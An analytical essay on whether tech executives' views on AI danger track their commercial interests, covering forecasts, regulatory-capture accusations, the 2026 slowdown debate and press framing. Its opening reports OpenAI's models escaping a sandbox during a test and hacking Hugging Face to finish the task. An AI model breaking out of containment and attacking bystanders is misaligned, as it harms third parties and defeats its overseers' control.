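These incidents contradict Andreessen on control, since OpenAI for a time did not control its own models. They also make it harder to say that AI "doesn't have goals", a line Fortune (2023) highlighted from his essay. While trying to finish a test, the models left the sandbox that was blocking them and broke into Hugging Face, a target they chose because it might help. Hugging Face's engineers had to deal with the break-in whether or not that behavior counts as having a goal.

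Andreessen could reasonably answer that the models got their goal from people, since OpenAI's staff set the test, and that there was no sign that they aimed to hurt anyone. The hack only partly meets the standard he gave Thompson, an AI doing devious things on its own initiative, because the models chose their method but not their goal.

Other details of the case favour Andreessen. He had argued that people should use AI to defend against AI, and Hugging Face said it had detected and analysed the attack largely with AI of its own. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that safety would come from open collaboration and giving defenders broad access to AI, not from companies working in secret. Andreessen had made a similar argument for open-source AI.

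Brockman's forecast has held up worse than Andreessen's. In January 2018 he told Musk that only OpenAI was on a path to solving safety, in broad strokes, by early 2021. Five years after that target date, OpenAI was investigating how its own models had escaped.

### Forecasts of catastrophe

None of this settles whether AI endangers humanity. Suppose one person had put the chance of an AI catastrophe over the past ten years at 1 per cent, and another at 20 per cent. An observer who began by trusting them equally, and who then saw ten safe years, should now trust the first slightly more:

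0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.80) ≈ 55 per cent.

After ten years without a disaster, the observer's estimate rises only from 50 to 55 per cent. The calculation also treats every year alike, but the systems of 2026 can do far more than those of 2016, so the lack of a disaster in the early years is weak evidence about the later ones.

Zuckerberg's 2016 comparison of AI with disease and violence, which TheBlaze reported, can be partly checked against later events. The Covid-19 pandemic began four years later, and the World Health Organization estimates that it led to about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021. AI has caused nothing comparable. Zuckerberg was right about which disaster was more likely to come first, but that does not help estimate the chance of the extinction that worried Musk.

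Zuckerberg also predicted in July 2017 that AI would "deliver so many improvements" to people's lives within five to ten years, as quoted in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Zuckerberg*. He was broadly right, since biologists now use AI's predictions of protein structures and millions of people use AI to translate or write. But the forecast was hard to prove wrong because he didn't say how large the improvements would be.

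The steps in Bostrom's argument for catastrophe are easier to check than the catastrophe itself. Machines would have to become very capable, pursue results their makers didn't intend, get past their makers' controls, and then do irreversible damage. By late 2026 the first three had happened in a limited form, but nothing close to the fourth had. In September Amodei cited the Hugging Face hack as a sign of how hard it had become to control such systems, and warned that AI could spread "persistent bots" around the internet that would be nearly impossible to remove. According to Wheatley, Musk and Altman both backed his call to slow down.

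The hack also counts against Musk's warning to the governors that people might get no chance to learn from AI's first serious failure. OpenAI itself described this failure as serious, and everyone survived it. Regulators had also acted before it happened. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, although the rules for general models became enforceable only in August 2026, a few weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Lawyers disagree about whether the act covers the two companies' incidents. The EU could open formal investigations as early as December, with fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

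## Whether the stated beliefs followed commercial interest

Forecasts haven't settled whether AI endangers humanity, so most people have to decide whom to believe. Executives in each camp make this harder by accusing the other side of taking its position for financial gain.

### Why a motive matters

An executive may stand to make money by warning about AI, but the danger may still be real. The executive's motives matter only to people who can't assess the danger themselves.

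How much they matter depends on how often the speaker would say the same thing if it were false. Suppose one in five old roofs leaks. A surveyor on a flat fee reports a leak in 95 per cent of leaking roofs and, by mistake, in 10 per cent of sound ones. A roofer who wants the work also finds 95 per cent of real leaks, but reports a leak in 80 per cent of sound roofs. Out of all roofs, 19 per cent leak and get a correct report. Another 8 per cent are sound but get a false report from the surveyor, or 64 per cent from the roofer. So once each has reported a leak, the chance that the roof really leaks is

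surveyor: 0.19 ÷ (0.19 + 0.08) ≈ 70 per cent

roofer: 0.19 ÷ (0.19 + 0.64) ≈ 23 per cent.

The roofer's report barely raises the owner's initial 20 per cent estimate that the roof leaks, but it doesn't lower it either. The owner would therefore be wrong to conclude that the roof is sound because the roofer is greedy. Andreessen comes close to this mistake when he dismisses safety researchers as "paid to be doomers", and so does anyone who rejects his essay merely because he invests in AI.

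### Four tests of sincerity

Nobody can see what an executive believes, but four questions help in judging whether his stated belief followed his commercial interest. Did he hold the belief before he had a financial stake in it? Did he say the same in private? Did he act on it even when doing so hurt his own interests? Did it change when his stake changed?

An executive's beliefs can match their commercial interests without being insincere, since some people start companies because of what they believe, as Hassabis did. Private letters aren't conclusive evidence of sincerity either, because they can be sales pitches. When Altman emailed Musk about AI in May 2015, he was writing to a very rich man who had publicly said he feared it.

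Spending money on a cause is evidence of sincere belief only if the person doesn't expect to get the money back. In August 2025 Andreessen's firm and Brockman helped launch Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million to spend on politicians who oppose strict AI rules. They evidently care about the subject, but they also stand to profit if the campaign succeeds. Asking whether a person's views changed when their financial stake did is no help for people whose stake never changed.

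| Person | Stake | Belief came first? | Same in private? | Acted at a cost? | Changed with the stake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | DeepMind shares until 2014; no OpenAI shares; xAI from 2023; Tesla throughout | Yes | Yes | Yes, about $38 million in gifts | His fear didn't, but his remedy did |
| Page | Alphabet shares with about a quarter of the votes | No sign of it | Known only from private talk | None known | Can't be tested |
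| Zuckerberg | About 13% of Meta's shares and 60% of its votes | No sign of it | Yes | Little | His forecast changed, his conclusion didn't |
| Altman | Runs OpenAI; said in 2023 that he owned no shares in it | Yes | Mostly | Yes, if he never receives shares | His view of regulation changed several times |
| Ma | About 6% of Alibaba in 2019 | Unclear | No private record | No | No sign of it |
| Andreessen | Partner in a firm that invests in AI; director of Meta | No sign of it | No private record | No | Can't be tested |

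Musk was afraid of AI in 2012, before he put any money into it, and he sounds, if anything, more frightened in his emails about DeepMind than in his speeches. His gifts to OpenAI were substantial, but they came to roughly a quarter of one per cent of his wealth, which Forbes put at about $14 billion in 2017. The same share for a household with $200,000 would be about $540. The gifts were also only 4 per cent of the $1 billion he had told Brockman to announce.

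Brockman raised the same doubt in notes from November 2017, which OpenAI published. After a talk with Zilis, he recorded that Musk wouldn't risk his own money or give up on Mars. If Musk really thought AGI would come first and change everything, Brockman wrote, "then why not?" The same notes include a partial answer from Musk, who said he had expected to be one donor among many, not to provide 70 per cent of the cash.

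The remedy Musk proposes has changed along with his commercial stake. He asked the governors for a government regulator in 2017, when he was a donor to a nonprofit. In the summer of 2026, when he owned a competing laboratory, he told The Economist that officials without deep technical knowledge would struggle to judge a new model. He preferred to give competitors a week or two to review it, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*. Competitors have the knowledge and a reason to find faults, but they would also see each other's work early, which would help a company that is behind the most. Musk may just have lost patience with governments, however, which never created the agency he wanted.

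Zuckerberg's record is nearly the reverse, since he went on opposing a slowdown after he stopped thinking that superintelligence was remote. He may have found a different reason for the same conclusion, but there is some ground to suspect that he reached the conclusion first. He did also hold his view in private, where he had no customers to impress, and invited Musk to dinner to argue for it.

Mark Zuckerberg's support for open-source AI followed Meta's interests more closely. In July 2024 he called it the way forward and pointed out that Meta's business didn't depend on selling access to models. A year later, when Meta was spending heavily on a new superintelligence laboratory, he wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it released. The change could reflect safety concerns, the size of the investment, or both.

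Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, months before he had a laboratory to promote. In his first email to Musk about a laboratory, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he said it would "aggressively support all regulation". The two men were also planning a public letter on regulation, which Altman suggested holding back until the laboratory was under way. That timing would have drawn attention to both the letter and the laboratory.

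Altman has been less consistent about regulation since then. In May 2023 he asked the Senate for a licensing agency. The following month Time magazine reported that OpenAI had privately lobbied European officials to weaken parts of their AI Act, arguing that general systems like GPT-3 were not in themselves high-risk. OpenAI could say that it wanted strict rules only for much more powerful systems. But in May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous for America's lead. By September 2026 OpenAI was asking for mandatory national safety requirements. These changes follow the political mood in Washington at least as closely as OpenAI's finances.

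If Altman was truthful when he told the Senate he had no shares in OpenAI, he gave up a great deal of money. At the $500 billion valuation the company reached in October 2025, a founder's stake of 5 per cent would have been worth $25 billion. He has had other rewards, including power over one of the most important companies in the world, and he invests in businesses, such as the fusion company Helion, that would benefit if AI needs more electricity.

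The evidence on the other three is more limited. Page seems never to have expressed his views on digital successors in public, and they had no publicity value for Google, so they are hard to see as a sales pitch. But he had wanted Google to build AI since its early years, and the belief that machines should inherit the future would have been comfortable to hold while his company was building them.

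In 2017, before he met Musk, Ma told Chinese business people to expect decades of social pain from new technology. He was still Alibaba's chairman and owned much the same stake as when he later became more optimistic, so his shares don't seem to explain the change.

Andreessen's critics tend to miss that his interests are mixed. He has sat on Meta's board since 2008, and Meta was giving its models away when he argued in his essay that open-source AI should face no barriers. But his firm had bought shares in OpenAI a few weeks earlier, and rules that shut out OpenAI's competitors would have made those shares more valuable. He opposed such rules anyway. A venture capital firm makes most of its money from new companies, however, so his position was probably still the most profitable one for him.

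### What expected returns did to OpenAI's founders

OpenAI's founders worried about their own incentives from the start. In June 2015, Altman proposed paying researchers partly in shares of Y Combinator's startups so they could get rich independently of what they built, which he thought "should eliminate some of the conflict". Musk complained in November that even this "muddies the alignment of incentives".

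The company they discussed in 2017 would have ended that separation, because the founders would have owned part of the AGI they were building. Zilis told Musk that Sutskever and Brockman would probably each want slightly more than a tenth of his stake. Musk wanted between 50 and 60 per cent of the company, so this meant at least 5 or 6 per cent for each of them.

In their September email, the two men admitted that they had let the idea of a financial return in two or three years "drive our decisions". They had thought their shares were good enough, "so why worry?" They compared themselves with AI experts who ignore safety because they don't really believe they will build AGI.

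People seldom invent confessions that make them look bad, so this one is unusually good evidence that money affected someone's judgement. Neither man had lied about the danger of AI, but both had put off asking who would control it, because the answer might have lost them the deal. Money usually affects judgement in this way. The four tests would have missed this influence, because both men were sincere, in private as well as in public.

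Musk and OpenAI drew opposite conclusions in court from the same entries in Brockman's journal, which ought to be even better evidence because he wrote it for himself. Musk's lawyers used a line from 6 November 2017, "we truly want the b-corp" (benefit corporation), to argue that the founders were secretly planning a for-profit company while Musk believed they were committed to the nonprofit. They quoted it alongside the passages in which Brockman worried about lying to Musk and stealing the nonprofit from him.

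OpenAI replied by publishing the conversations around that line. Sutskever had said he had "some pref for b-corp" but could be happy in a nonprofit. Altman cared most about keeping the other two motivated, and offered to work out a benefit corporation if they wanted one. Brockman then ranked their options, with a benefit corporation with suitable controls first, a well-funded nonprofit second, and leaving to start something of their own third. OpenAI adds that Musk and his staff knew about the preference.

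OpenAI's reading of that line is the fairer one, because a ranking of options is weak evidence of a conspiracy. But the longer extracts don't always support OpenAI. In one, Brockman writes, "the true answer is that we want him out." In another, he puts OpenAI's needs for 2018 at no more than $150 million and says extra money wouldn't make it move faster. OpenAI's main defence is that donations could never have paid for AGI, and the founders did expect to need $10 billion eventually. But that shortage was still years away, so it can't fully explain why they wanted a company so badly that autumn.

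Personal motives were part of the explanation. In notes from September, which Musk's lawyers also used, Brockman asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. In the same journal, he worried about whether it was moral to push Musk out and whether a rival project at Tesla would end badly for the world. He seems to have wanted to get rich and to do the right thing, and to have been unsure whether he could do both. The jury didn't have to choose between these two readings of his motives, because the outcome depended on when Musk had sued.

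In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that governments often distrusted advice from companies and that OpenAI could offer them "trusted, unbiased policy advice." He thought this was a reason to try to stay a nonprofit. Once OpenAI had investors, officials had the same reason to distrust its advice as any other company's.

### LeCun's accusation and Hassabis's reply

In late October 2023, days before Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, Yann LeCun accused the leaders of three of Meta's competitors of exploiting fear. He wrote to Tegmark on X that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were engaged in "massive corporate lobbying" and were trying to capture the regulation of their industry, and that Tegmark, Hinton and the researcher Yoshua Bengio were giving them ammunition. If the campaign succeeded, LeCun thought, governments would restrict open-source AI and a handful of companies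 would control the technology.

Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of this and that DeepMind was not seeking regulatory capture. He divided the risks into three kinds, which were immediate ones such as misinformation, deliberate misuse by criminals or hostile states, and the longer-term danger of AGI. He said people should not wait until just before something dangerous happened to start discussing the AGI risk, because the work would take time.

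LeCun's charge doesn't fit Hassabis well. Hassabis had frightened Musk with the same danger in 2012, before Google owned any part of DeepMind, and he later turned down a larger offer from Facebook partly because Zuckerberg wouldn't accept an ethics board. LeCun also had a commercial interest, since Meta had released Llama 2 for download that July and limits on open release would have hurt the company. But he had tried to talk Musk out of his fears about AI over dinner in 2014, and he kept arguing against such fears after he left Meta to start his own company.

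The more interesting part of LeCun's argument applies even if everyone was sincere, because honest people can ask for a law that happens to shut out small competitors, much as Yandle's Baptists helped the bootleggers. Hassabis's reply only partly answered this. If criminals can misuse a powerful model, letting everyone download it is dangerous, and a company can't recall a model once people have copied it. LeCun feared concentrated power more than misuse. Both dangers exist, and a rule that reduces one can easily make the other worse.

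### The positions of September 2026

Accusations of regulatory capture returned in September 2026. OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face two months earlier, and researcher Jacob Coxon had just left Anthropic, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". On 12 September, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down. Musk posted "Dario is right" about an hour later. Altman agreed at half past twelve, New York time, and Hassabis at seven in the evening (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

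Berkowitz adds that Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Berkowitz must mean recent calls, because Musk signed the pause letter in 2023.

None of the four wanted to stop. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued for slowing the improvement of model capabilities so that safety work could keep up. Amodei wanted independent evaluators inside each laboratory, with the same kind of access as employees. He also wanted companies and democratic governments to coordinate, and eventually to reach some agreement with authoritarian governments. Altman also promised to admit evaluators, and he told Fortune that OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

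Zuckerberg disagreed three days later. He wrote that people wouldn't want AI agents that didn't do what they asked, so laboratories already had a strong reason to make them behave. As evidence, he said Meta had delayed its new agent, Muse, over safety and security concerns. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," he added (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, 2026). Later that month he again opposed an industrywide slowdown but accepted that individual companies might pause (Reuters, *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown*, 2026).

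Customers can punish a company whose agent books the wrong flight, but they are less likely to notice harm to someone else. OpenAI's models harmed Hugging Face, which hadn't asked them to do anything, and a customer whose agent finishes the task may never learn what damage it did along the way. Zuckerberg also mentioned legal liability, which does cover bystanders. But a company can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets, and the worst kind of disaster would leave nobody alive to sue.

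| Executive | Position in September 2026 | Known cost by early December | How it could have helped his company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Slow down, with evaluators and coordination | A training delay of at least six weeks | Anthropic was ahead and might have kept its lead |
| Altman | Agreed and promised evaluators | No sale of shares to the public in 2026 | OpenAI could help to write the rules and gain time on Anthropic |
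| Musk | "Dario is right" | None reported | More time to catch up |
| Hassabis | Right direction, details to settle | None reported | Google can afford any likely rule |
| Zuckerberg | Each company should set its own pace | A delay to Muse, of unstated length | Meta could catch up without restrictions |

Money could explain any of these positions. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Amodei called for a slowdown when Anthropic was winning, had just had two profitable quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares. A general slowdown might suit the leader, but it might equally suit a company that is behind, and Meta, which was behind, opposed it. If commercial interest can account for both support and opposition, it can't show which executives were sincere, and what they gave up is more informative.

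Karpf is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine, but he still doesn't think the industry should police itself. Sutskever and Brockman took a similar position with Musk in 2017, when they objected to the control he would have had rather than to his intentions.

### Sacks's dare

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI adviser until March and still chairs his council of science advisers, answered Amodei and Altman that Saturday night. He told them to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know this was "another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick.

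He particularly objected to what the companies wanted in return. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, he said they should stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and stop asking for an approval process that would replace ordinary product liability. He thought the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was for the companies to agree not to build it.

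This is a good test of sincerity, because the companies would have to give something up and get nothing in return, but it is a worse way to slow an industry. A company that slows down alone falls behind those that don't, as Musk had told the governors nine years earlier. The companies could avoid this by slowing down together, but American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products. The agreement Sacks recommended might therefore need the exemption he refused.

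He also questioned the motives of people with less to gain. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports his suggestion that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated". Leaving a company that is about to sell shares is normally costly, so doing it is evidence of sincerity. If Coxon resigned as part of a plan, that evidence is weaker, though Coxon could still be right about the risk. Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the whole thing was "becoming a panic", the same word Andreessen used for it in 2023.

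The New York Times reported in November 2025 that Sacks still held hundreds of investments in companies with ties to AI. He rejected any suggestion of a conflict of interest. His investments are a reason to check what he says about regulation, but they don't show that it is wrong.

### What the companies have done since

Anthropic took up part of the dare. On 30 November Amodei disclosed that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay was meant to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained network. Amodei said no incident had prompted it.

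He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay risked nearly half of it. But the company also benefited, because better security protects its most valuable property from thieves. The benefit to everyone else may have been small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

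In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he was working on AI's risks by 2016, five years before he helped found Anthropic. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interest, but thinks that at other times it doesn't. He also notes that it is still racing to build superintelligence, which pushes others to race as well.

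Musk had endorsed Amodei's essay in three words, but by early December there were no reports of a similar delay at his laboratory or at Google DeepMind.

Axios reported in December that Sacks had called Amodei's November proposals regulatory capture too. Amodei asked for federal rules that would let states pass stricter ones, and said that complying with them should not protect AI companies from lawsuits. A company seeking protection would be more likely to ask for the opposite, which counts against Sacks's charge. However, the proposals would also require risk assessments and outside testing, which a company with Anthropic's income can pay for far more easily than a new competitor can.

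## How the press reported the disputes

Few people heard the executives argue at length. Most learned about the disputes from news reports, and reporters had to decide what each dispute was about before they could write about it.

### Two ways to report an argument

Researchers call a reporter's choice of what to emphasize "framing." The communication scholar Robert Entman defined it in 1993 as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more prominent, so as to promote a particular view of what the problem is, who caused it or what to do about it. *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) uses his definition. A frame needn't contain anything false. A reporter could have accurately described the last week of July 2017 with either "Musk insults Zuckerberg" or "Technology leaders disagree about slowing AI."

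Readers of the first headline will think the problem is hostility between two rich men, so they will want to know who started it and who came off worse. The second headline leads readers to ask what could go wrong with AI and what would be lost by a delay. The quarrel is much quicker to report, because a reporter needs only a tweet and a quotation and doesn't have to find someone who understands neural networks.

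Chuan and colleagues also distinguish episodic framing, which presents a subject through a single event or example, from thematic framing, which puts it in a wider context. A report on a quarrel is almost always episodic, but it can still explain what the quarrel is about if the reporter gives the explanation enough space.

### Seven articles from July 2017

Headline writers treated the exchange between Musk and Zuckerberg as a comic fight. Silicon Republic's *AI bunfight erupts* (2017) proposed a special edition of *Celebrity Deathmatch*, a television series in which clay models of famous people fight to the death. IBTimes UK similarly headlined its article *Billionaire bun fight*.

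The table lists seven fuller articles, which show what readers learned beyond the headline. Six report on the exchange, and only the one from TheWrap, an entertainment news site, quotes an AI researcher. The other five include SiliconANGLE's *Elon vs. Mark* (2017) and an article in the NZ Herald. The seventh article, Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*, appeared about a week earlier, before Zuckerberg had said anything. The last column is a rough estimate of how much of each text gives reasons for a view about AI, as opposed to insults, background and descriptions of the barbecue.

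| Article | How the headline presents the dispute | People quoted | AI researchers | Space for arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samuelson | Musk "dissed" Zuckerberg | Both men and a Twitter user | None | Almost none |
| ITPro | Musk "slams" Zuckerberg | Both men | None | A quarter |
| SiliconANGLE | "Elon vs. Mark" | Both men | None | A third |
| *Musk, Zuckerberg duel over artificial intelligence* | A duel | Both men | None | Two-fifths |
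| NZ Herald | "Billionaire burn" | Both men | None | Half |
| TheWrap | Two "adversaries" | Both men, a professor and an OpenAI spokesman | One | Three-quarters |
| Discover | Experts answer a warning | Musk, four researchers and an author | Four | Nearly all |

Samuelson's report for Fortune began "Popcorn, please." Samuelson wrote that Zuckerberg had listed ways AI would improve people's lives, but the report named none of them. The AFP report explained several of Musk's fears but left out Zuckerberg's points about safer cars and better diagnosis, so its readers could easily have thought only Musk had an argument.

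The NZ Herald's headline, "Billionaire burn", was a poor guide to its article, which quoted both Musk and Zuckerberg at length. The article included Musk's explanation that car accidents and faulty drugs harm some people, while AI threatens civilisation as a whole. SiliconANGLE pointed out that Musk hadn't said how Zuckerberg's understanding was limited. It also quoted an earlier open letter in which Zuckerberg complained that people had oversimplified the discussion of AI into "existential fear-mongering", and that sensationalism pushes readers towards extremes. His complaint about framing was reasonable, but he also gave reporters sensational material by calling his opponents irresponsible during a barbecue.

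TheWrap phoned people who worked in the field and got a comment from OpenAI, Musk's own laboratory, that the other five reports on the exchange missed. Jack Clark, who handled strategy and communications there, said that superintelligent robots becoming our overlords was very far off and might not even be possible, which made the danger sound more remote than Musk did. Sameer Singh, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, thought machine consciousness probably wouldn't arrive in his lifetime. The article ended by noting that Musk was paying for research that could help AI develop in the direction Zuckerberg wanted.

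ITPro covered both Musk's speech to the governors and the later quarrel. In its report on the speech, on 17 July, it cited two Google researchers and estimates of how automation would affect jobs and economic growth. In its report on the quarrel eight days later, it quoted only the two executives, but noted that they agreed on a universal basic income for people who lost work to AI.

Two of Discover's contributors agreed that Musk was worrying about the wrong thing but disagreed about regulation. Oren Etzioni said that AI needed regulation "like the Pacific ocean needs global warming", while Toby Walsh, a professor of AI in Sydney, wanted governments to start regulating immediately. Walsh was concerned about biased algorithms, autonomous weapons and the loss of privacy, which he called the problems of "stupid AI". A reader who knew only Musk's and Zuckerberg's positions would have expected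 anyone who doubted Musk's fears to oppose regulation.

Seven articles are too few to show what was typical, and reporters who covered a speech had more material than those who covered a thirteen-word tweet. But the articles do show that reporters could quote researchers on an ordinary deadline.

### How reporters carried the quarrel

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes an email that Alex Thompson of The New York Times sent to Musk's aide, Sam Teller, on 27 April 2016. Thompson was writing on behalf of the columnist Maureen Dowd, who had recently interviewed Musk. Dowd wanted to know whether Musk had any reaction to Zuckerberg's public comments since the interview, in particular his "labelling of Mr. Musk as 'hysterical'" and his lecturing of people who spread fear.

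Asking people to respond to criticism before it appears in print is normal and usually fair, but Thompson's message made Zuckerberg's criticism of Musk look more like a campaign than it was. It combined remarks Zuckerberg had made on three occasions between January and April. One of them, about choosing hope over fear, wasn't about AI. The message also used the word "hysterical", which was harsher than what Business Insider had reported from the German interview.

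The question was about Zuckerberg, but Musk's reply was about AI and did not mention him. Musk sent it to Teller five hours after Teller forwarded the request. He compared AI to a double-edged sword and gave the example of Microsoft's chatbot, which had shown "how quickly it can turn incredibly negative". Users had taught that chatbot to post racist messages within a day of its release the month before.

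He was less restrained the following summer, when the two men again argued through other people rather than directly. A business newspaper reported what Zuckerberg had said in his broadcast, and a Twitter user named Darren Cunningham shared the article with the words "Zuckerberg blasts" and tagged Musk. Metz reproduces both Cunningham's tweet and Musk's reply, which said Zuckerberg's understanding was limited. Tweet ID numbers contain the time of posting, and they show that Musk replied about two minutes later. Musk may have known about the broadcast already, but he was replying to someone else's summary of it.

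Reporters then looked for further signs of the dispute. When Zuckerberg congratulated his researchers on a prize that evening, Fortune (2017) asked why he was "going further out of his way" to express enthusiasm for AI, and interpreted the congratulations as a reply to Musk. City A.M.'s *Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk are embroiled in a geeky spat* ended with a poll, "Who would win in a fight?", in which readers could vote for Musk, Zuckerberg or AI.

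The executives contributed to this. Musk chose to answer in public with an insult, which had about 36,000 likes by June 2018, while his 2014 tweet recommending Bostrom's book and comparing AI with nuclear weapons had about 3,100. He had far more followers by 2017, so the comparison exaggerates how much people preferred the insult. But both he and editors could see which kind of tweet got more attention.

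### The cage fight

On 20 June 2023, six years after the City A.M. poll, and with Meta preparing a competitor to Twitter, Musk wrote that he was "up for a cage match" with Zuckerberg. Zuckerberg replied the next day, "Send Me Location". For almost eight weeks, news outlets around the world compared the men's weights, training and chances and discussed where they might fight. On 13 August Zuckerberg said that Musk wasn't serious and that it was time to move on, and the fight never took place.

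The proposed cage fight between Musk and Zuckerberg was about social networks, so it belongs more to the history of their rivalry than to the argument over AI. It was also useful publicity for Meta, which launched Threads, its competitor to Twitter, two weeks after the challenge. In the same eight weeks, Musk announced xAI and Meta released its Llama 2 model for download. Unlike the fight, those decisions affected who would control AI. Technology reporters covered both decisions, but only a count of articles could show whether the fight took attention away from them.

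### The trial of 2026

Reporters at Musk's trial against OpenAI could draw on sworn testimony, much of it personal. The Nightly ran a headline about Brockman telling the jury he feared Musk, and Bloomberg Government ran one about a "hair-raising" chat. Mahoning Matters led with Musk's threat to make Altman one of the most hated men in America.

The "hair-raising" story reported Altman's recollection that Musk had considered leaving control of OpenAI to his children. It sounds like gossip, but whether one person should be able to bequeath AGI is among the most serious questions in these disputes. Readers could hardly have understood it from an article that left out the personalities.

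Because the judge had excluded existential risk from the case, reporters covering the testimony could write little about the danger of AI. To explain why the founders had feared an AGI dictatorship, they had to go back to the founders' emails or ask someone outside the court.

The verdict was also hard to summarize in a headline, because the jury decided only that Musk had sued too late. "Jury rules against Elon Musk" was accurate, but someone who read only the headline might have concluded that OpenAI had kept its promises. The Piedmont Exedra's headline, *The jury leaves us hanging*, better conveyed what remained undecided. These are individual examples, and only a systematic study of the trial coverage could show which kind of report was more common.

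### What larger studies found

In a content analysis, researchers collect many articles and record the same features of each. Three of these studies used different methods to count who got to speak about AI.

In *An Industry-Led Debate*, a study for the Reuters Institute, Brennen and Nielsen examined eight months of coverage in six British news outlets. Nearly 60 per cent of the articles were about new products, announcements and initiatives, including running shoes and sex robots, according to the Oxford Martin School's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018). A third relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives or other senior managers. One article in eight referred to Musk, more than twice the share that relied on government sources.

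Chuan and colleagues searched five American newspapers from January 2009 to September 2018 and found 2,485 articles that mentioned artificial intelligence, well over half of them in The New York Times. Three trained students coded a sample of 399. *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) covers eight newspapers in Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States from November 2020 to November 2022. Eleven people read the articles, found 1,588 that interpreted AI, and recorded who offered each interpretation.

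| Study | What the percentages count | Business | Scientists or academics | Government or politicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen and Nielsen | Articles based on such sources | 33% | About 17% | About 6% |
| Chuan and colleagues | Articles citing at least one such source | 65% | 29% | Few, but rising from 2015 |
| Zai and colleagues | Interpretations of AI | 13% | 12% | 3% |

The figures from Zai and colleagues are low because journalists supplied 63 per cent of the interpretations. Among the other sources, business people and scientists supplied nearly equal shares, so business may have been less dominant by 2020, or less dominant in the newspapers Zai and colleagues chose.

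The researchers also repeated the analysis by computer, which put politicians at 33 per cent, about ten times the share that human readers found. The program counted people who appeared as the subject of a sentence, whether or not they offered an interpretation of AI. The British figure for Musk calls for similar caution, because an article that refers to him may discuss his warnings at length or only mention that he owns Tesla.

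Quarrels and warnings were a small part of the coverage. Chuan and colleagues judged threats to be the main topic of 34 of the 399 articles they studied, while the most common topic, business and the economy, accounted for 143. Most articles (61 per cent) reported on particular events, but those about threats were more likely than others to discuss broader themes. This suggests that newspapers did not cover AI's dangers mainly as a series of spats.

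The coders rated how specifically each of those articles described a risk. The articles tended to be fairly specific about job losses and privacy, but vague about threats to human existence. Samuelson's report is similarly vague, since it includes Musk's view that AI was the greatest risk to civilisation but not his reasons.

The tone of AI coverage had been changing since before the feud. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) summarises Fast and Horvitz's analysis of 30 years of New York Times coverage, which found growing concern about losing control of AI alongside hope for its use in healthcare. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) used software to identify language about risk and danger, and found significantly more of it after ChatGPT's release. References to "AI risks" with no further explanation also became more frequent. Reporters had more reason to mention danger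 by then, with the heads of the leading laboratories signing a statement about the risk of extinction from AI.

### Whether the coverage changed anyone's mind

A content analysis shows what newspapers printed, and Chuan and colleagues say they don't assume that the coverage changed readers' opinions. Testing whether it did requires an experiment in which different people read different versions of a story.

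In *From Skynet to Siri*, Obozintsev (2018) ran an experiment on students at an American university using four articles about AI: one presented it as social progress, one as a Pandora's box, one as both and one as neither. Only the article with both frames had a clear effect, making students feel more positive about AI. The frames produced no other discernible change in their emotions or opinions. Many students, describing AI in their own words, mentioned threatening computers and killer robots from films, so a single news article may have done little to change impressions formed over years of watching films like *The Terminator*.

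Failing to find an effect is weak evidence that none exists, unless the experiment is large. Suppose half of the readers of one article think AI is dangerous. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a second article raises the share to 55 per cent, researchers need about 1,570 people in each group. A student experiment rarely has that many participants, so it could easily miss changes that would matter across a country.

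*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reported three online experiments, which involved more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a Zurich research network. Stories about existential risk made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about harms already happening. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not come "automatically" at the expense of present ones.

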